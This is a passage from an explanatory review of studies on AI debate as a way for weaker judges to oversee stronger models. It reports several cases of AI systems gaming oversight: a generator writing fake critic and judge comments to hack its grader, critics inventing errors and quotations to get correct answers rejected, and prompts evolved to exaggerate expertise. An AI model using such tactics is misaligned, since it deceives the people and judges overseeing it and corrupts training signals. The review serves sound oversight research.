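Evidence from the human judges is also weaker than it looks from the headline result. In earlier rounds of the study, people judged debates by GPT-4 models with no optimization, with best-of-4 and with other combinations. Their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, including in the final test with best-of-16. It was lower when GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 were the debaters, even though GPT-3.5 also used best-of-16. Each round used different questions, which could hide a small effect of optimization, but the visible difference in accuracy is between models.

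For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped rising at about n = 16. This may not be a real limit, because the researchers also raised the sampling temperature for best-of-32, and they suspect this made the arguments too varied for selection to help.

The GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate when GPT-4-Base, an earlier model without chat training, selected the arguments instead of GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy rose less clearly with persuasiveness. The two models preferred different arguments. The judge did better when the optimization targeted its own preferences, which is the reverse of the usual worry about reward hacking. This is also a practical problem, because developers who want to help human judges usually have to optimize against a model of the judges' preferences.

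The result is also somewhat surprising because, among the 16 candidate arguments, those for the wrong answer varied more in persuasiveness, as scored by the model. In a simple model of selection, this gives the false side more room to improve, yet the true side's advantage grew. One possible reason is that the scores were probabilities. If the best arguments for the right answer already scored close to 100%, the scale would hide differences between them.

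### Why consultancy went the other way

The same methods made consultants more persuasive, but those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, so the LLM judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection could improve the defense of wrong answers more.

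Another explanation, which Arnesen and colleagues offer, is that the judge agreed with almost everyone. GPT-4-Turbo sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of the consultants defended wrong answers, so a judge that agrees with 90% of them must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers and can't be more than 60% accurate. The judge also accepted nearly all the right answers already, so optimization had more room to raise its acceptance of wrong ones.

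Arnesen and colleagues tested an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo judge and found that it agreed with their consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had been trained to persuade. They therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which made it more sceptical and better calibrated. When they then trained consultants to persuade this judge, its rate of agreement rose from 36% to about 50%. Its accuracy showed no clear trend, which means that its agreement rose about equally for right and wrong consultants.

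So accuracy doesn't have to fall in consultancy, and at least part of the fall probably came from an agreeable judge. But this can't be the whole explanation for people. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study also struggled with consultants defending wrong answers, and their accuracy differed less between right and wrong consultants when the consultants were weaker models. In 74% of the consultancies that people got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from the consultant. The consultant would quote whatever seemed to support its answer and leave out passages that contradicted it, so the judge couldn't tell whether any existed. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to find passages that contradict the other side's answer.

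### The role of verified quotes

Khan and colleagues also varied the evidence available to the judge. GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16, argued using only quotes, only its own arguments, or both.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotes, because the false side could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw quotes alone, so adding the debaters' arguments helped the false side more than the true side. The main experiments used both quotes and arguments because people find the combination easier to read.

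It is harder to credit debate itself with all of the benefit because an outside tool ruled out invented evidence for the judge. The juror in Wei and colleagues' trials had no way to check for such evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right. They expect useful debates to rely on something the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulations.

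The tool confirms that the quoted words appear in the story, but not that they support the answer. LLM judges also sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to.

### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the result holds when training changes the debaters' weights. They used the same kind of hidden-story questions and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4. It then improved by debating copies of itself:

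1. Each time one side has to speak, the model writes two alternative speeches.
2. The debate continues separately from each alternative. Since each side speaks twice, this produces four possible endings.
3. At each ending, the judge gives its confidence that this side is right. A speech's score is the average confidence over the endings that follow from it.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring speech more probable relative to the other one, and the size of the difference affects how strongly.

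The correct answers play no part in this process. The researchers collected about 7,500 pairs of speeches in each of two rounds.

With this training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the trained debater, a modest increase but very unlikely to be due to chance. Training a consultant the same way produced no such increase.

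Training also changed how the two models quoted the story. The debater quoted 96% more words than it had before training, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant's result varied so much that it was barely statistically significant. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first.

The researchers then replaced the judge with an unmodified GPT-4o not used in training, and compared the win rates of successive versions of each model under the two judges. For debaters, the correlation was 0.98, so the versions that did best with one judge also did best with the other. For consultants, it was 0.51. Debaters seem to have learned ways of arguing that persuade judges in general, whereas some of what the consultants learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

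Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters gain less from low-effort tactics when they face an opponent. For example, a speech with no evidence may look adequate by itself but poor next to one with several quotes. Repetition and confident assertion work equally well for either answer. If both debaters use them, neither answer gains an advantage, so training debaters to use these tactics can't make the judge more accurate.

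### Comparison or refutation

Arnesen and colleagues separated the benefit of refutation from the benefit of seeing two cases instead of one. They averaged results over different stages of training.

| Set-up | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately; the two results are averaged | 72% |
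| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers; each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and 7 of those points required no interaction between the two sides. Averaging two separate judgments added 4 points. Averaging corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too sceptical, and it helps when one side has much stronger evidence. Showing the judge both cases together added the other 3.

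The last 2 points may not come from refutation either. The speakers in double consultancy had trained without an opponent, so their arguments may have been worse. The judge was also as accurate in debates with only opening speeches as in debates with replies. The debaters may have been too weak to refute each other well, or the judge may not have benefited from their refutations.

Other studies also found little benefit from longer debates. Khan and colleagues' LLM judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, reducing debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Replies may matter more once models train against a judge. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn for rebuttal helped compensate for a weaker judge.

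These results show that opposing arguments can help a judge, but they don't confirm the theory's central claim, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A judge who just prefers the side with better quotes would produce much the same pattern. Relying on quotes would be enough for questions about a short story, but would be less useful when a debater can produce a long argument whose error is hard to find.

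### Studies that found little or no gain

An earlier study, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), trained models based on Claude 2 to debate questions about stories the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the opposing answer. Reinforcement learning made debaters more persuasive, and adding best-of-n sampling made them more persuasive still, but neither had a strong effect on the judge's accuracy.

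Training the judge worked better. Radhakrishnan trained it to predict the correct answers while the debater was learning to persuade it, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps. A judge that received the same training but never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement didn't come from learning to guess answers from the questions alone. Accuracy dropped considerably when one debater was much stronger than the other, which supports the usual practice of having a model debate itself.

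Radhakrishnan thinks the models' limited abilities probably explain why debater strength showed no effect. The lack of replies may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because debates with only opening speeches worked well in Arnesen and colleagues' study.

The judge in a hidden-story debate lacks information, whereas a person supervising a more capable model may have all the information but lack the skill to use it. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study therefore covered nine sets of questions, only three of which hid a text from the judge. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

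Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but a judge answering alone was a harder baseline. On hidden-text questions, debate beat that baseline for every judge except the weakest. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

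Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised debaters' Elo ratings but did not clearly improve judge accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. It is only mild because choosing from four arguments is very little selection, and the debater model made the choice rather than the judge.

They also found that all five debaters they compared were more persuasive when defending the right answer. This honest advantage seemed to grow slightly with overall persuasiveness on hidden-text questions, but showed no clear trend on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The judge's accuracy also varied less on those questions, perhaps because it could rely on its own knowledge instead of the debaters. So even when debaters have an honest advantage, optimizing them to persuade won't necessarily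 increase it.

### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

A developer who has some questions with known answers could optimize debaters to help the judge answer them correctly rather than to win. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by optimizing the debaters' prompts on how to argue, without changing the models' weights.

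They began with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they ranked the prompts in each family and dropped the lower half. A language model then wrote new variants of the rest. In one family, kept as a control, they dropped the best prompts instead. In the persuasion version, a prompt's rating depended on winning debates. In the truth version, two prompts formed a team, and their rating depended on whether the judge reached the right answer. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters played all the roles.

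The paper's main result is that rewarding persuasion led to less overfitting than rewarding truth. In 10 of 12 conditions, the gap between accuracy on the training questions and accuracy on new ones was smaller with the persuasion reward. The two rewards' gaps differed most, by 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model trained on only three questions. With 100 questions, they differed by about 0.6 to 3.2 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap with the truth reward.

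However, a smaller gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones can occur without better arguments. Suppose every prompt would lead the judge to the right answer 70% of the time on average. Some prompts will get all three training questions right by luck, and the truth reward will select those. They will score 100% in training and about 70% on new questions, a gap of 30 points. The persuasion reward never uses the correct answers, so it doesn't favor the lucky prompts, and its gap should be close to zero whether or not it improves the arguments. Accuracy on new questions is a better measure. Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasion reward often matched or exceeded the truth reward on new questions, which is useful because persuasion needs no answer key.

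Reedi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's persuasiveness and judge accuracy on new questions, for the smallest model trained on ten questions. They included prompts they had deliberately made worse, which probably strengthened the correlation. In one run with 100 questions, prompts for rational argument led for most of the experiment, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive prompts instructed debaters to exaggerate their expertise and claim wide support for their position. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't optimize for persuasion alone because doing so can reward deception.

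### Tests with newer models

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication of Khan and colleagues' experiment, also found that debate can beat consultancy without any optimization. More recent studies, again without optimizing the debaters, have tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and stayed roughly the same with consultancy (51% before, 49% after). Because the debate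 group started 10 points lower, its final accuracy was only 9 points higher, much less than the 19-point difference in improvement.

The results for LLM judges were mixed. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and made no significant difference to two Gemini models or GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Without a debate, the larger models were right at least 84% of the time, so they had less room to improve than judges did on the hidden-story questions.

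*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. The study covered five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. Neither had to defend an assigned answer, which made consultancy a fairer baseline. Debate beat consultancy for three of the pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Removing the replies made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the earlier results, because access to a hidden story gives debaters a large advantage over the judge.

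Neither study can show whether optimization would help or harm today's debaters, because the evidence still comes from models such as GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini 1.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all far weaker than the best models of 2026. Many of the human judges' errors in Khan and colleagues' debates came from honest debaters choosing poor quotes. A current model would probably choose better ones, which should help judges find the truth. Better models may also refute their opponents more effectively, so the finding that replies add little may not hold for them.

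Other weaknesses of the old models may have made debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and Kenton and colleagues warn that honesty training may have handicapped the dishonest side. Carro and colleagues still had to guard against this with Claude Opus 4.5 by requiring each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument. Honest debaters' measured advantage may therefore come partly from models' reluctance to argue for falsehoods rather than from the strength of true arguments. Choosing among 16 arguments would leave much of that reluctance in place, but long training that rewards winning from either side could remove it.

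## What happens when a generator and a critic are trained against the same judge?

In the generator-and-critic form of debate, the generator argues for an answer it chose, and the critic argues that the answer is wrong. The generator's reward is the share r of the judge's verdicts that favour it, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Unlike a debater with an assigned answer, the generator can increase its reward by choosing correct answers more often.

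After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its criticisms push the generator towards correct answers.

Training rewards the generator when the judge accepts a wrong answer and the critic when the judge rejects a right one. The false positive rate measures only the first error, so these experiments also need the *false negative rate*, the share of right answers that the judge rejects.

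### The generator without a critic

In their 2026 experiments on competition mathematics, Kenton and colleagues first trained the generator alone in three runs. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, fell steadily.

The generator learned to impersonate the judge, or a critic that didn't exist in these runs, by adding commentary to its solutions that called them sound. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used unproven shortcuts and authoritative language, and sometimes called the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so this decline came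 entirely from changes in the generator's output.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 may already have been typed or may come at any of k + 1 places in the order, and adding up these k + 2 possibilities for every choice of remaining letters gives 704. Below its solution, the generator wrote a critic's report listing no flaws and a judge's comment praising the logic. The real judge repeated the generator's argument and accepted 128.

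### Adding a trained critic

In the debate runs, one model played both generator and critic under different prompts, with about half of each training batch going to each role. The critic saw the generator's solution but not its private reasoning. Three runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, and a fourth gave it different instructions.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
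|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run.

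A gain of two points is small for a method that needs more training steps and more complicated software. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of falling as it did without one. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

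Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and the generator learned from only half of each batch. A generator that changes more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower training wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak, and the players seem to have stopped improving well before the end. When the researchers tested each version of the generator against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, the generator's progress levelled off at about 40% of training and the critic's at about 25%. There was no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

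The generator still took shortcuts, but it didn't develop the hacking behaviours that dominated the runs without a critic. One plausible reason is that a fake critic's report is less convincing when a real critique follows it. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which behaviours debate prevents, or why accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with the answer key.

The critic learned two main tactics. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. In one debate, the generator found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a boundary value was possible. The critic replied that, at that value, an equation that needed three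 positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer.

The instructions to the critic made little difference. In most runs, it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But the reward overrode the prompt, and by the end the critic rarely conceded and behaved like one instructed to attack.

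Two simpler changes to single-player training did worse than the unmodified version. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred made the generator learn to hack the judge sooner, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell faster after the peak. Neither change gave the judge input from a critic looking for mistakes.

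### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. A generator trained alone hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's correlation with the truth, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. Accuracy on new problems was lowest when the generator was trained alone, higher with a critic, and highest when the generator could also reply.

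Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start but deteriorated at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, apparently because a single critique already kept its verdicts stable.

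Elasky and colleagues found that their judges did no better with rebuttals, but they measured verdicts without doing any training. They caution that speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

The debates were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read both sides, but neither player had learned to argue the way the researchers had hoped.

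### Why the critic needed a word limit

All of these results depend on limiting the length of the critic's attacks. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that in early runs without a limit, the critic's long attacks won debates and made the generator's accuracy collapse. The researchers then told the critic how many words it could use and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess, but didn't limit its private reasoning. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

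They believe that debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players. The critic has a structural advantage because it sees the answer before it writes and can tailor its attack accordingly. The generator has to write an answer that will survive any attack.

A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors properly, and it addresses only one known weakness of the judge. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a policy that couldn't use one flaw often exploited another. Critics under the word limit tried other tricks, including capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic" flaw, but these weren't effective enough to ruin training. They might have been in a longer run or with a less careful judge.

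The mathematics task may also have made the critic's job unusually hard. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, not whether the reasoning is sound, and flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. So a critic that exposes a faulty step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

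To find out what was limiting the critic, Kenton and colleagues trained it separately, using the answer key and solutions from a fixed generator. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It had more trouble convincing the judge than telling right solutions from wrong ones.

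The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. In ordinary debate training, the critic always argues for rejection, so it also earns rewards by exploiting the judge's blind spots. The researchers think exploiting blind spots is much easier to learn than convincing the judge of the truth in every case.

### Critics that get right answers rejected

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in which the critic did learn to hack the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both generator and critic on problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer of their two debate formats, the generator could reply to the critique, and the critic then gave the final response.

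The generator's accuracy rose during training and ended up higher than that of a generator trained without a critic, but lower than that of one trained on the answer key. After about 50 training steps in the longer format, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, usually by calling it an incomplete or inadequate proof. It also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct and then attack it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, false rejections also rose, but more slowly and by less. That judge could classify almost all the answers correctly at the start, and debate gave the generator no clear advantage over the other training methods.

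The gain in accuracy is tentative because these results come from one random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger because the behaviour appeared with both judges and was obvious in the transcripts.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues had restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, perhaps to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly correct answers has few real errors to find, so it can often win only by bluffing. The length of the critiques may also have mattered, since 768 tokens allow several times as many words as Kenton and colleagues allowed. In both experiments, a critic with enough room to write learned to mislead the judge.

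Judges can believe critics too readily even before training rewards the critics for misleading them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (expanded version, June 2026) reports the judge's recall separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong. Recall is the share of the cases the judge should recognize that it classifies correctly.

| Critic and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
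|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

The researchers conclude that the judges were probably accepting the critics' opinions without checking the solution themselves, though they were told to check it. Part of the drop in accuracy must come from the difficulty of the questions, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judges would also do worse alone.

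The transcripts support the rubber-stamping explanation for some judges. Elasky and colleagues counted how many correct verdicts included the judge's own check of the answer. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B did its own check in 67% to 82% of these cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate nearly always did their own check.

In these experiments, the critic could agree with the generator and wasn't trained to win. One commenter on the post objected that this is closer to giving a grader extra help than to adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that their format isn't adversarial. Deferring to such a critic works well if the critic is usually right. But a critic whose reward is 1 − r gets less reward when it admits that an answer is correct, and a judge that defers to it will reject correct answers. Debate without training can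 therefore look better than the same debate would after the critic has been trained on that reward.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method that removes much of the reward for bluffing. The critic names a specific requirement that it predicts the answer will fail, and an external validator checks whether the answer meets it. Both the generator and the critic are trained on the result, so an unfounded objection earns the critic no reward if the validator is reliable. The method is better suited to tasks such as programming, where a critic can propose a test case and a computer can run it, than to tasks that only a persuadable judge could check.

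### Does a misled judge matter if the answers improve?

If developers discard the critic, they might not care that it has been misleading the judge. Wells and colleagues consider this argument but still think the critic's behaviour may be their most important finding. Arcadia Alignment points out that the generator's accuracy can rise even if the judge's doesn't, because the judge's verdicts only need to be informative on average.

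A short calculation shows why. Suppose the generator is right on a share q of problems, and the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The generator's average reward is then

f + q(t − f)

so being right more often raises the reward whenever t is greater than f. The size of the incentive depends on the difference between them, which statisticians call Youden's J. In the invented cases below, 75% of the generator's answers are right.

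| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward for being right (t − f) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 80% |
| Critic often wins unfairly | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 60% |
| Critic nearly always wins | 5% | 3% | 2 points | 28% |
| Generator has hacked the judge | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 75% |

In the second row, the critic has cut the judge's accuracy by 20 points, but a right answer still earns 40 points more than a wrong one. This may have happened in Wells and colleagues' experiment. In the third row, the critic wins so often that the generator gains almost nothing by being right, which may explain why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit. In the last row, the judge is still 75% accurate, but its verdicts are nearly useless for training.

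Kenton and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a misleading critic need not make the generator less accurate. In an experiment with the weakened judge, they told the generator to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The generator soon ignored its instructions, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing it. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the generator reached roughly the same peak accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this was a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency learned in training.

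Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones, because it teaches the generator that bad reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. This is true when each answer's reward is independent of the others. But if the algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a right answer that the judge rejects becomes less likely whenever the judge accepts one of the others. False rejections then also train the generator in the wrong direction, though they do little damage if the judge rejects wrong answers even more often.

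A stronger reason to worry about the critic is that it shared its weights with the generator in both experiments, so the model that learned to bluff would later answer questions. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that debate is mainly meant to stop models from learning bad behaviour through mistakes in supervision, because such behaviour might spread beyond the task. Rewarding the critic for inventing errors is such a mistake. Separate weights would avoid the problem but double the memory needed. Neither experiment tested whether the critic's dishonesty affected the model's behaviour elsewhere.

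A misled judge could also do more harm on tasks without a single correct answer. In mathematics, the generator's best defence against an aggressive critic is usually a correct answer. For a policy recommendation or a research plan, the safest answer might commit to very little, which gives the critic nothing to attack. Carro and colleagues call debate a promising training method on the evidence so far, but they consider it an open problem how to stop models from exploiting the judge.

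### Does the critic need training?

Training causes most of the critic's bad behaviour, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic and generator together is essential. In their preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the generator gave results no better than having no critic at all. Arcadia Alignment found almost the opposite using best-of-n.

Arcadia Alignment's method measures what happens when either player becomes more selective. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of every solution. Qwen3.6-35B, acting as judge, gave each pair of solution and critique a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then worked backwards:

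1. For each solution, they calculated the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques and submitted the most damaging one.
2. They used these averages to rank the solutions and calculated how often the generator would submit each one as the best of n.
3. They checked how often the submitted solution was actually correct.

All the samples came from a fixed pool, so the researchers could change n and m separately without generating new samples. They could also add 20 rebuttals to each critique, although this took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The main experiment therefore covered only 28 questions, drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

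Without a critic, selecting programs for the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. On the visual puzzles, the same selection improved accuracy by about 20 points, so the judge's weaknesses depended heavily on the task. Adding a critic that was prompted but not optimized reduced judge-hacking on both programs and proofs. But when the critic submitted the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one, the generator's average accuracy hardly changed. The result was similar with other judges and with 30 randomly chosen questions.

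Rebuttals improved accuracy on programs and puzzles, but on Lean proofs they raised the generator's win rate and lowered its accuracy. On the proofs, giving the generator enough extra thinking tokens to match the debate's length worked better than debate. Debate still worked better on programs and puzzles, so its benefit there didn't come just from using more text.

The effect of optimizing the critic varied between questions, which the average result doesn't show. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where better critics could find an input on which the program failed. It hurt on a problem where even the best critic couldn't find such an input. However, one of Arcadia Alignment's own examples shows that a judge can't always tell a sound counterexample from an unsound one.

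The program in that example used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. When one critique failed to find a counterexample, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The judge's estimate fell to zero when another critique gave the example of a starting point with one neighbour on each side, and stated that the average was 4 steps while the formula gave 6. The true average is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach a neighbour and then an average of four to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict from a critique with faulty arithmetic, so it may have responded to a specific and confident claim without checking it.

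A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests why choosing the most damaging critique added so little. With this amount of optimization, extra critiques helped a lot when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over all of them, which reduces the noise in each solution's score. Using the extra critiques to find the most damaging one helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

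Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that training the critic is useless. The method used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit. The generator may also have been optimized too little to learn how to get around an ordinary critic, which would have left no problem for a better critic to fix.

The two findings may therefore be compatible. An untrained critic and an unchanging judge form a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimization to find flaws in any such source, however intelligent it is. A long training run could find flaws that best-of-n may be too weak to reach. A critic trained alongside the generator can respond to the generator's new tricks.

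However, there is little evidence that training the critic is essential. Kenton and colleagues describe their runs with untrained critics in a single sentence, alongside runs that allowed draws. Those critics were models accessed through an outside service, so they may have differed from the trained critics in other ways too. Wells and colleagues also say they still want to test an unchanging critic. A direct test would train the same generator twice, once against a critic that keeps learning and once against a frozen copy of that critic, and continue both runs well past the point where accuracy peaks.

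### An attempt to train prover and estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims and has a reason to be accurate instead of always negative. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made an early attempt to train models for this kind of debate, using questions about long passages. They started with 1-billion-parameter Llama models and later tried 3 and 8 billion. They trained the estimator to match stronger models' checks of the final sub-claims, and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

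Neither player learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that reinforcement learning may be unable to find the honest strategies that theory predicts, or their claim that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Training barely changed the smallest prover, whose KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so its behavior isn't evidence of where the incentives would lead. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't measure obfuscated arguments, the problem the method was designed to solve.

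## Do honest arguments gain as much as false ones?

True claims may be more persuasive than false ones when someone argues for both with the same effort. This difference in *level* is easy to confuse with a difference in *gain*, which would make that lead grow or shrink as the effort increases.

In a hypothetical case, a weak arguer convinces 60% of listeners when defending true claims and 30% when defending false ones, while a strong arguer convinces 80% and 65%. Both arguers are more convincing when defending true claims, but the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 15. A study that tested only one arguer would miss this drop. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the average scores set the starting gap and the spreads determined how it changed.

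Training a model to persuade increases the effort that goes into its arguments, so the effect on a judge depends on how much more persuasive that effort makes honest arguments and false ones. Most studies with human listeners test each persuader at a single level of skill, so they measure how persuasive the arguments are but not how much they improve with effort. These studies can still show where training would start from, and a few give a rough idea of the gain by comparing weaker persuaders with stronger ones.

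### Paid persuaders in a quiz

In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a partner who tried to steer them to an assigned answer, which was right or wrong at random. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might not help.

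| Condition | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | – |
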